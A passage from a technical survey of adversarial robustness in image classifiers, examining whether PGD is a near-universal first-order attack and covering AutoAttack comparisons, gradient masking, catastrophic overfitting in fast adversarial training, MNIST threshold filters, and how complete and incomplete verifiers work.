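Ten restarts account for 1.8 of the 3.0 points, and a much longer attack with better settings accounts for another 0.7. Only the last 0.5 needed a new method, so someone with computing time to spare could have found most of the difference with PGD.

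As a claim about attacks with comparable budgets, the conjecture does worse here than the small differences in accuracy suggest. AutoAttack lowered accuracy half a percentage point further than the largest PGD run while using roughly a hundredth as many gradients. Its cross-entropy part alone, which uses at most a few hundred gradients, left accuracy at 44.75%, within a quarter of a point of that run.

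"Tuned PGD" also covers more than standard PGD. Gowal and colleagues searched over step sizes, losses and update rules, including Adam, an optimizer that scales each pixel's step by the recent history of its gradients. They found that the usual combination of gradient signs, cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of about a tenth of the radius was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested in the previous year. Some of the 0.7 points may therefore come from a better method after all.

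On the TRADES network, tuning the attack lowered accuracy far more than adding computation did. A published attack with 1,000 steps and fixed settings had left 56.53% accuracy. Gowal and colleagues used the same number of gradients, in 20 runs of 50 steps with better settings, and lowered accuracy to 54.05%, a drop of about 2.5 points. Using 180 times as many gradients lowered it by only another 0.35 points, and switching to MultiTargeted with the same 180,000 gradients lowered it by 0.63 more.

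On MNIST, the large PGD run by Gowal and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 88.21%. Only four of the contest entries reduced it further, the best of them by another 21 images in 10,000. PGD is nearly as strong as any other attack on this network if it gets 1.8 million gradients per image. The choice of method matters much more for short attacks. Liu and Tsang ran each attack five times for 200 steps from a single start. Average accuracy was 92.79% under PGD, 92.33% under PGD with quantized gradients, 90.56% under Distributionally Adversarial Attack, and 90.18% under a combination of the last two. The combination lowered accuracy by 2.6 points more than PGD did with the same number of gradients.

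Liu and Tsang also compare attacks with 50 restarts, but this comparison is less reliable. They list MultiTargeted at 88.36% for 200 steps and 50 restarts, which is exactly what Gowal and colleagues got by combining it with the margin loss at 2 million gradients per image. Liu and Tsang's figures for interval attacks and Distributionally Adversarial Attack also match leaderboard entries, one of which merged the results of several settings. They probably copied these scores instead of rerunning the attacks on an equal budget. Their own runs with 50 restarts are more reliable, and gave 89.49% for PGD and 88.35% for the combined attack.

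In the broadest equal-budget comparison, Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD and six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) for the same number of steps on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks when all used cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with the ratio loss. The networks' average accuracy was lower under Auto-PGD than under the most successful single version of PGD, by 0.8 points with cross-entropy, 1.0 with the margin loss and 1.9 with the ratio loss. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD lost showed signs of gradient masking, and a constant step of $2\varepsilon$ worked best on those networks.

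Croce and Hein also tracked the loss, which is what the conjecture, read literally, is about. On PGD-trained and TRADES networks for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than PGD with momentum at every budget they tried, from 25 to 1,000 steps. The PGD runs levelled off at lower values whatever their fixed step size, so the early levelling-off in the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues partly reflected the step rule. Since Auto-PGD is a first-order attack, one such attack finds better maxima than PGD on these networks. The only room for dispute is whether they are "significantly" better, and the difference in accuracy is usually a percentage point or two.

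### Second-order attacks

The conjecture does not cover attacks that also use second derivatives, which might in principle do much better than first-order attacks. Neither contest leaderboard lists a second-order attack, so the contests don't allow a comparison. Gowal and colleagues note that most researchers avoid higher-order methods because they are inefficient, although they could be used, especially on inputs with few dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full matrix of second derivatives has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries.

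For many classifiers there is also a mathematical reason to expect little from them. Networks built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, compute class scores that are piecewise linear in the pixel values. Inside each piece, the second derivatives of the scores are zero. An attack on the margin then has no second-order information to use. Cross-entropy still curves, but only through the probabilities:

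$$\nabla_x^2 L = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities and the rows of $J$ are the gradients of the class scores. With ten classes, ten gradients are enough to compute this matrix exactly. A first-order attacker who may choose which score to differentiate can therefore learn everything that a second-order attacker learns at the same point.

These loss surfaces are hard to search because of how the gradient changes from one linear piece to the next, which the second derivative at a single point doesn't capture. This argument doesn't apply to networks with smooth activation functions, which some recent robust models use. Second derivatives could help in attacking those networks, but only experiments can show how much.

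### The leaderboards since AutoAttack

Adversarial training has improved a great deal since the contests. RobustBench's April 2026 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 ranks the original PGD-trained network 79th out of 99, with 44.04% accuracy. The leader, a very wide network trained with 300 million synthetic images, has 73.71%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) write that adversarial training and methods that clean up the image before classifying it still dominate the strongest widely adopted results. Their own network uses neither and reaches 76.63%. Its output is partly random, so they tested it with a different version of AutoAttack, and they warn against comparing its accuracy directly with the leader's.

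RobustBench does not list accuracy under plain PGD, but Croce and Hein's results give a rough idea of how much it overestimates the robustness of strong networks. For the top four networks in their 2020 CIFAR-10 comparison, accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy was 2.2 to 4.1 points higher than under the full set of attacks. For the original PGD-trained network, the difference was 0.7 points. Ordinary PGD is usually weaker than Auto-PGD, so its gap would probably be somewhat larger. Attacks on cross-entropy thus overestimated robustness more as training methods moved away from the original, even though the four networks were all adversarially trained in some form.

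Other attacks can succeed where AutoAttack fails. RobustBench invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, and publishes the best known estimate of each network's accuracy beside AutoAttack's. For eleven adversarially trained networks, the original papers used MultiTargeted as well as AutoAttack. Adding it lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.13 percentage points, or at most 13 images in 10,000.

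The corrections are larger where the designers added an unusual component:

| Network and component | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked network with MeanSparse (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| Fourth-ranked network with MeanSparse (2024) | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with a substitute gradient |
| MixedNUTS, an ensemble (2024) | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive AutoAttack |
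| Stable neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus images transferred from the base network |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations and also interferes with the gradient. With a smooth substitute for this operation in the backward pass, Auto-PGD broke another 2.2% of the test images on the first network and 3.1% on the second. The 75.28% that topped Bunzel's comparison was therefore too high, and by best known accuracy the network with MeanSparse is now slightly behind the one without it. Auto-PGD is a form of PGD, which suggests that the difficulty was in getting useful gradients rather than in how to follow them.

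For most networks on the leaderboard, the best known accuracy equals the AutoAttack figure. This is limited evidence that these networks resist other attacks, because the figures would match whether determined attackers had failed to lower the accuracy further or nobody had tried.

### Approximately universal, but not a guarantee

These are the main results for networks with fixed weights:

| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Best later accuracy | Attack | Year |
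|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST contest, PGD-trained | 89.62% | 88.00% | Guided Local Attack | 2021 |
| CIFAR-10 contest, PGD-trained | 47.04% | 44.00% | PGD from diversified starts | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 56.53% | 53.05% | PGD and MultiTargeted combined | 2019 |
| ImageNet, Robustness library | 33.38%, as reported | 27.6% | AutoAttack | 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial interpolation | 68.7%, as reported | 36.45% | AutoAttack | 2020 |

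The ImageNet network was attacked at a radius of 4/255. Its later figure comes from 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so sampling error alone can't explain the drop of nearly six points.

Over years of effort, specialists lowered the two contest networks' accuracy by 1.6 and 3.0 points, and PGD with more computation would have caused most of that drop. By comparison, many defences from the same period lost 30 points or more to a standard set of attacks that nobody had adapted to them. If a "significantly better" attack is one that would change one's view of the network, the conjecture has held up well for PGD-trained networks, with a partial exception for short attacks on MNIST.

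The same results look worse as a share of the images that survived PGD. On MNIST, 8,962 images survived PGD with 50 restarts, and later attacks broke at least 162 of them, or one in 55. On the CIFAR-10 contest network, a later attack broke at least one in 15 of the images that survived 20-step PGD, and on the ImageNet network the share was about one in six. An attacker who can choose which image to submit needs only one of these, so average robustness matters less to the attacker than to a researcher.

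The small gaps can mislead researchers too. An error of three points is harmless when one defence is 20 points ahead of another, but many papers on adversarial training claim improvements of only one or two points. Gowal and colleagues give an example from ImageNet. A network with extra denoising layers looked more robust under PGD than an otherwise similar network without them, but the two did equally well under MultiTargeted.

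Adversarial interpolation training is the clearest evidence against the broad claim that any network that withstands PGD will withstand all first-order attacks, however it was trained. Its network's reported accuracy under attack was far higher than that of any PGD-trained network of 2017, but other gradient attacks then cut that accuracy by almost half. Networks trained against PGD and close variants of it have a good record against other attacks, but a high score against PGD does not show that other kinds of networks will do as well.

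## When training makes gradients misleading

A good record for PGD on one network need not hold for the next, because training changes the loss surface that the attack has to search. Let $A(\theta,x)$ be the perturbation that the training attack finds for image $x$ on a network with weights $\theta$. Adversarial training lowers

$$\rho_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x+A(\theta,x), y)\right],$$

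which can't exceed the true worst-case loss $\rho(\theta)$. A lower $\rho_A$ can therefore mean a lower $\rho$ or just a weaker attack, and the training loss looks the same in both cases.

Each weight update treats the perturbation as fixed and is computed only to lower the loss at that one perturbed image. As a side effect, it also changes the loss surface near the training images, and some of these changes make the gradients misleading for the next attack. When that happens, the attack returns harmless perturbations with a low loss, and training has little left to correct. This is called gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them.

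### Training against a single step

FGSM training is the clearest case. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at radius 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

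The FGSM-trained network is almost perfectly robust to FGSM, but PGD makes it misclassify every test image. The undefended network does slightly better against PGD.

The 95.1% accuracy on attacked images is suspicious even without the PGD result, because it is higher than the network's accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label and produces only a narrow range of perturbations, so the perturbation can be a clue to the label. Adding a small random change before the FGSM step doesn't expose the problem, because accuracy is still 95.0%.

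*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) traced the failure to the shape of the loss. It plotted the loss of a network trained with an FGSM-type attack along the sign of the network's own gradient and along an orthogonal adversarial direction taken from another network. Adversarial training had made the loss curve sharply near the data points, so a linear approximation at the original image produced harmless perturbations.

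Small radii are an exception. Mądry and colleagues note that the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same adversarial examples as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

### Catastrophic overfitting

For a few years most researchers took FGSM training to be useless at larger radii. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work if each FGSM step starts from a random point in the perturbation set. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at radius 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

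| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

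The best FGSM version took 12 minutes to train and the PGD version took 69. In every failure, accuracy under PGD on the training images suddenly fell to zero, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Their simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stop when it collapses.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass over the training data), test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Anyone comparing the two attacks at epoch 20 would have correctly concluded that FGSM was solving the inner maximization almost as well as PGD, but this was no longer true a few epochs later.

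Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because it spreads the training examples through the whole perturbation set, whereas plain FGSM uses only the corners, where every pixel changes by exactly $\varepsilon$ (or not at all). Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with 10-step PGD but moving every finished perturbation to a corner. The network reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% without this change, so examples from the interior aren't necessary.

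Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. Plain FGSM produces a perturbation with $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If the attack starts at random, takes a step of size $\alpha$ and clips the result, the root-mean-square length is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

For the recommended step of $1.25\varepsilon$, this comes to about $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, as if every pixel had moved by 7/255 instead of 8/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255.

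To measure how linear the loss is, they compare the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the perturbation set around it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\right].$$

This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the set, in which case FGSM finds the exact maximum. It is near 0 if the two gradients have unrelated directions. Alignment dropped sharply when the network collapsed. This also happened in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require depth or a huge number of weights.

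Random starts are a partial remedy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, so a short training run can end before it happens.

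Another remedy is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, which adds a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a cruder method, which trains on plain FGSM and switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapses. The network collapsed and recovered several times but remained robust, whereas training with random starts and no PGD batches failed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

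### How many steps the training attack needs

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high at the larger step of 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network has learned to classify correctly at roughly the distance from the original input where its training examples lie, but can be wrong at smaller distances.

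They also offer an early warning. Single-step training already computes the gradient at the starting point, to build the perturbation, and then backpropagates from the perturbed image to update the weights. Carrying that second pass one layer further, to the input, gives the gradient at the perturbed image for almost no extra computation. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which they call PertAlign, began to fall at batch 3,775 of one CIFAR-10 run. Accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated only around batch 3,825. (Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch in that run, but it takes additional backpropagation to compute.)

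SORA itself uses the two gradients to choose the step size. It keeps a running average $v$ of the ratio $p^\top g'/\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the gradient before the step, $p$ its signs and $g'$ the gradient after the step. If the gradient hasn't changed, the ratio is 1. The largest step allowed for the next batch is

$$\alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

when $v$ is below 1, and $2\varepsilon$ otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the cap is 0.063. A nearly linear loss with $v = 0.9$ gives the cap, $v = 0.5$ gives 0.04, and $v = 0$ gives 0.02. SORA then draws a separate random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$ for every pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the rule chose the cap almost all the time. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, it kept adjusting.

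PathMNIST is also where SORA made the most difference. Two earlier remedies for catastrophic overfitting had 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SORA reached 35.54%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its margin over the better of the two was only 1.4 points. So a remedy that looks reliable on the usual datasets can fail on a new one. SORA avoids collapse, but short PGD still overstates its robustness. In an ablation experiment on PathMNIST, a network trained with the same method had 45.56% accuracy under 10-step PGD, ten points above the AutoAttack figure.

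Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders "don't need strong adversaries during training". That is true as long as the gradient hardly changes across the perturbation set, a condition that gets harder to satisfy as the radius grows. At 8/255, training with one well-chosen step gave robust accuracy 4.6 points lower than training with seven steps. At 16/255, even with early stopping, single-step training from random starts reached 22.24%, while 10-step PGD training reached 30.65%. More steps help because each linear approximation then has to hold over a shorter distance.

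No number of steps is safe in principle, though. Training against one-step attacks produced a loss surface on which those attacks fail, and training against ten-step attacks could likewise produce one on which ten steps fail but a thousand succeed. 10-step PGD training did not collapse at 8/255 in any of the CIFAR-10 experiments above, but that result may not hold for other networks. Each new network has to be tested with an attack considerably stronger than the one used in training.

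### Adversarial logit pairing

Something like this can happen with PGD in adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018. The method adds a penalty to adversarial training for any difference between the class scores (logits) of an image and those of its perturbed version. The penalty is small if no perturbation can change the scores much, but it is also small if such a perturbation exists and the attack doesn't find it in the steps it has.

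The defence seemed robust under PGD, but its accuracy fell when researchers ran the attack for longer. Wong and colleagues list it among the defences that stronger attacks defeated, citing an evaluation by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye.

This case bears more directly on the universality conjecture than FGSM training does. A longer PGD run exposed the defence, so the case doesn't show that another first-order attack beats PGD at an equal budget. It does show that good results against a few dozen steps of PGD aren't enough to treat a network as secure.

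### Tests for masked gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference that year. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, gradient masking that results from the defence's design and not just from what the network happens to learn. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

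*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three kinds of misleading gradients, each with its own countermeasure. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. The attacker can replace that part of the defence with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, so the attacker averages over many random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, and the attacker can often avoid them with a change of variables.

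A network can also mask its gradients without anyone intending it. Athalye and colleagues give five warning signs:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks, which don't use the network's gradients, do better than attacks with full access.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
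5. A larger radius doesn't make the attack more successful.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner believe that PGD training doesn't cause obfuscated gradients, because their own attacks succeeded on some images without contradicting Mądry and colleagues' claims, and because Mądry and colleagues had already run all their tests for it. They list the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack as 47%. The published numbers fit their view on two of those tests. Accuracy was lower under 20-step PGD (45.8%) than under single-step FGSM (56.1%), and adversarial images made using an independently trained copy did less damage than those made using the network's own gradients.

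Later citations tend to omit the limits of this verdict. Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not catch every case of masking. For example, the FGSM-trained network easily passes the first test, because PGD beats FGSM on it by 95 points. Masking is always relative to an attack, and the first test detects only gradients that mislead iterative attacks more than one-step ones. Random sampling is a weak test too, because random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

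They also tested each defence only on the harder of its datasets, so they never examined the MNIST network. That network does show the second warning sign, because the gradient-free Square Attack beat every gradient attack in AutoAttack on it.

### The claim that PGD training shatters gradients

In an appendix to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) dispute the verdict. They argue, based on a toy problem with two input values, that PGD training works by shattering the gradients around the data. The two classes lie on parallel lines at heights 0 and 2, so the best boundary runs halfway between them at height 1. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a small network on this data with PGD adversarial training and mapped the gradient of its loss.

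The gradient was close to zero almost everywhere except near the boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then attacked test points with a radius of 1, just enough to reach the boundary. FGSM reached it, as did the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. PGD stopped short because it had used part of its perturbation to move parallel to the lines. They infer that the network learned gradients that are small but correct on the data and curve away just off it, and that it had overfitted to PGD in particular. This would count as masking by the first warning sign of Athalye and colleagues.

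The near-zero gradients are weak evidence. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. So any classifier that is confident about points far from its boundary, even a perfectly robust linear one, will have tiny gradients there.

The sideways movement is harder to dismiss, but it may be a fault of the attack Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ran. They say FGSM and BIM succeed because these methods ignore the size of the gradient. The $\ell_\infty$ version of PGD that Mądry and colleagues used also ignores it, since it uses only the signs and is essentially BIM with a random start. The PGD in the toy experiment was apparently a different version, perhaps the $\ell_2$ one that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had implemented for their other experiments, so its failure is little evidence about the attack in the conjecture.

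The other difficulty is the toy experiment's small scale. Its network had one hidden layer of 100 units, and a straight line separates the two classes. On the CIFAR-10 network, the attacks rank in the opposite order, with PGD about ten points stronger than FGSM. The appendix is best read as an illustration of how adversarial training could bend gradients away from the boundary, not as evidence that this happened in the networks of Mądry and colleagues.

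### Thresholds on MNIST

For the MNIST network there is direct evidence, because the network is small enough for people to inspect its weights. Mądry and colleagues did so in an appendix of their own. The first layer has 32 filters, and the PGD-trained network uses only three of them. Each of the three has a single non-zero weight, so it doesn't combine neighbouring pixels at all. It takes one pixel value $x$ and computes

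$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0,\ \alpha x-\beta),$$

which is zero until the pixel is brighter than a threshold. Both contest networks, the public one and the one that was secret at first, had learned this independently.

The full version of *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) gives approximate values for the secret network. Two filters switch on at a brightness of 0.3, with slopes of 0.6 and 1.34, and one switches on at 0.7, with a slope of 0.86. Most pixels in an MNIST image are either black (0) or white (1). The lower threshold equals the training radius, so an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.3 at most, which leaves all three outputs at zero. Lowering a white pixel to 0.7 changes the outputs, but the two filters with the 0.3 threshold stay on and the change is smooth.

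The derivative of each of these filters with respect to a black pixel is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to that pixel is also zero, apart from small contributions from the other 29 filters. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.3 cannot change the pixel enough to make any difference, so this zero is accurate and the network has really removed those adversarial examples.

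The same zero gradient is misleading when the attacker may change individual pixels by larger amounts. Within an $\ell_2$ radius of 2, for example, an attacker can turn four black pixels fully white. All three filters then switch on at those pixels, with outputs of about 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26, and the model's answer may change. But PGD can't use the gradient at the original image to choose those four pixels out of several hundred, because the loss is flat until a pixel crosses the threshold.

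Some masking may also occur in the $\ell_\infty$ case. Handwritten strokes have grey pixels at their edges, and a pixel with a value of 0.1 can rise to 0.4 and cross the threshold even though its gradient starts at almost zero. This could partly explain why Square Attack and repeated restarts are so useful on MNIST, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation on the contest network.

It is unclear how much of the robustness comes from thresholds alone. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) found that the PGD-trained network did not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. But when Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled that network on every test image.

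### Training on three norms at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh studied what happens when the training attacks include some that thresholds can mask. They trained MNIST networks against first-order attacks in $\ell_\infty$ (radius 0.3), $\ell_2$ (radius 2) and $\ell_1$ (radius 10, where the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes). One version runs all three attacks on every training image and trains on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss.

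This network looks about equally robust in every norm when measured with gradient attacks. The strongest of these attacks left 71.7% accuracy in $\ell_\infty$, 70.0% in $\ell_1$ and 71.8% in $\ell_2$. Tramèr and Boneh then added gradient-free attacks and found 52.4% accuracy when they counted an image as robust only if every attack in every norm failed on it.

That drop combines two effects, since an image also has to survive all three norms at once. The $\ell_2$ results on their own isolate the masking better. Here the Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to look for a small perturbation, and the Boundary Attack uses only the network's final answers:

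| MNIST network trained against | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack | All $\ell_2$ attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 78.1% | 78.4% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| $\ell_2$ attacks | 74.7% | 74.5% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| All three | 75.7% | 71.8% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The figures come from 1,000 test images, so differences of two or three points mean little. The 64-point difference in the first row means the gradients there are nearly useless. In the last row, the gradient-free attack accounts for up to 16 points. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network trained on all three norms uses thresholds to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and that these thresholds hide its weakness to attacks in the other two norms. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that its own MNIST networks are also reasonably robust to first-order attacks but weak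 against gradient-free ones.

The comparison between the first two rows is the most worrying. The network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks does better under $\ell_2$ PGD than the network trained against $\ell_2$ PGD. Tramèr and Boneh point out that it also has a lower loss on the $\ell_2$ training objective. The network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks is truly robust because its training missed this lower-loss, masked solution, which a better optimizer might have found.

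This is a counterexample to the premise that PGD remains reliable against networks trained against it. The training attacks took 40 to 100 steps each, so the failure can't be blamed on single-step attacks. The result doesn't contradict the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, who trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks only, where thresholds provide the robustness they appear to. Tramèr and Boneh didn't find similar masking on CIFAR-10, where the $\ell_\infty$-trained network had 52.7% accuracy under a gradient-free $\ell_1$ attack and 17.6% under a gradient attack.

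### What transfer and gradient-free attacks can show

If adversarial images made on another network (a transfer attack) do more damage than images made by the same attack on the target itself (a white-box attack), the target's gradients must be misleading. This test showed no sign of such gradient masking in the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 64.2% accuracy on images made on an independently trained copy and 50.0% under the white-box attack.

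The choice of the other network matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues ran transfer attacks between many pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, including these wide ones:

| Attack and network that supplied the gradients | FGSM-trained target | PGD-trained target |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the target itself | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| FGSM on a copy with the same training | 92.2% | 67.0% |
| FGSM on an ordinary network | 53.7% | 85.6% |
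| 7-step PGD on the target itself | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| 7-step PGD on a copy with the same training | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD on an ordinary network | 56.5% | 86.0% |

If the FGSM-trained network had been tested only with FGSM, images transferred from a copy would have revealed almost nothing, because the copy had learned the same defect. Images from an ordinary network would have exposed the defect by lowering accuracy to 41 points below the white-box result. For the PGD-trained network, however, images from a copy are the harder test, and those from an ordinary network barely affect it.

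A successful transfer attack is therefore strong evidence that the target network is vulnerable. A failed one is only weak evidence that it is robust, because the two networks may share a defect or their gradients may point in different directions. Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of separately trained networks became less correlated with larger networks and stronger training attacks, so the test is less powerful for these networks, where it is most needed.

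Gradient-free attacks don't depend on a second network, but they are inefficient. On an ordinary MNIST network with no defence, the full version of Tramèr and Boneh's paper reports 72.1% accuracy under a gradient-free $\ell_1$ attack and 13.0% under a gradient-based one. The same gradient-free attack would make many fragile networks look robust. When the $\ell_\infty$-trained network was attacked in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, a gradient-free attack left 98.5% accuracy and PGD left 91.1%. This is consistent with useful gradients, but also with a gradient-free attack too weak to find adversarial examples.

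Comparing average accuracies can also hide some masking, because an attack that is weaker overall may still break images that the stronger one can't. On the network trained against all three norms, $\ell_2$ accuracy was 59.7% under the Boundary Attack, well below that under either gradient attack, but combining the attacks lowered it to 56.0%. Mądry and colleagues report their white-box and transfer accuracies separately, so readers can't tell how many of the CIFAR-10 images that survived PGD would have been misclassified under the copy's perturbations.

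## How PGD compares with exact and certified answers

Attacks alone can't show how well PGD finds adversarial examples, because they may all miss the same ones. The later attacks on the CIFAR-10 contest network showed that PGD had missed adversarial examples for at least 304 of the 10,000 test images, but they couldn't show the total.

A verifier is a program that reads a network's weights and tries to prove that no allowed perturbation causes an error. A complete verifier, given enough time, either finds such a proof or produces an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier only bounds the worst case, so it may fail to certify an image that is safe.

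### How a verifier works

Verifiers are easiest to build for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), because they are piecewise linear. Finding the lowest margin within one linear piece is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, but the number of pieces makes the full search difficult.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put all the pieces into one problem. Their verifier first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on each unit's input $s$ over the perturbation set. If $u \le 0$, the unit always outputs zero, and if $l \ge 0$, it always passes its input on unchanged. Either way it is stable and can be treated as linear. An unstable unit, with $l < 0 < u$, needs a binary variable $a$ that records whether it is on. Its output $r$ then has to satisfy

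$$r \ge s,\quad r \ge 0,\quad r \le s - l(1-a),\quad r \le u\,a,\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $r=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $r=s$. The result is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

For example, suppose a network has one input $s$, which the attacker can set anywhere between −1 and 1, and one unit with output $r=\max(0,s)$. Let the margin be $1.2 + s - 2.5r$. The simplest way to bound it is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst value of each term separately. Here $s$ is at least −1 and $r$ is at most 1, so the margin is at least −2.3. This proves nothing, because $s=-1$ and $r=1$ can't occur together. Splitting on the unit gives two easy cases:

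- If the unit is off, then $s\le 0$ and the margin is $1.2+s$, which is at least 0.2. There are no errors here.
- If the unit is on, then $s\ge 0$ and the margin is $1.2-1.5s$. This falls to −0.3 at $s=1$, which is an adversarial example.

A gradient attack would miss this error from half of all random starts, as in the one-dimensional example of Gowal and colleagues. If the coefficient were 2 instead of 2.5, the margin would be at least 0.2 in both cases, and the split would prove the input safe.

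Branch and bound applies the same idea to larger networks. The verifier propagates bounds through the layers and discards a branch once its lower bound on the margin is positive. If it finds an adversarial example, it stops. Otherwise it splits the branch on another unstable unit and computes tighter bounds for both halves. Mixed-integer solvers also work this way, using a linear program to bound each branch. Interval arithmetic is fast, but its bounds get looser with every layer, so Tjeng and colleagues use it first and solve slower linear programs only for units that still look unstable.

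### The hardness result and network size

A network with $n$ unstable units can produce up to $2^n$ branches. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no verifier can be efficient on all of them unless P equals NP.

Their proof builds a network out of a logical formula. A clause such as "A or B or C", with each variable equal to 0 or 1, becomes

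$$1-\max(0,\ 1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)),$$

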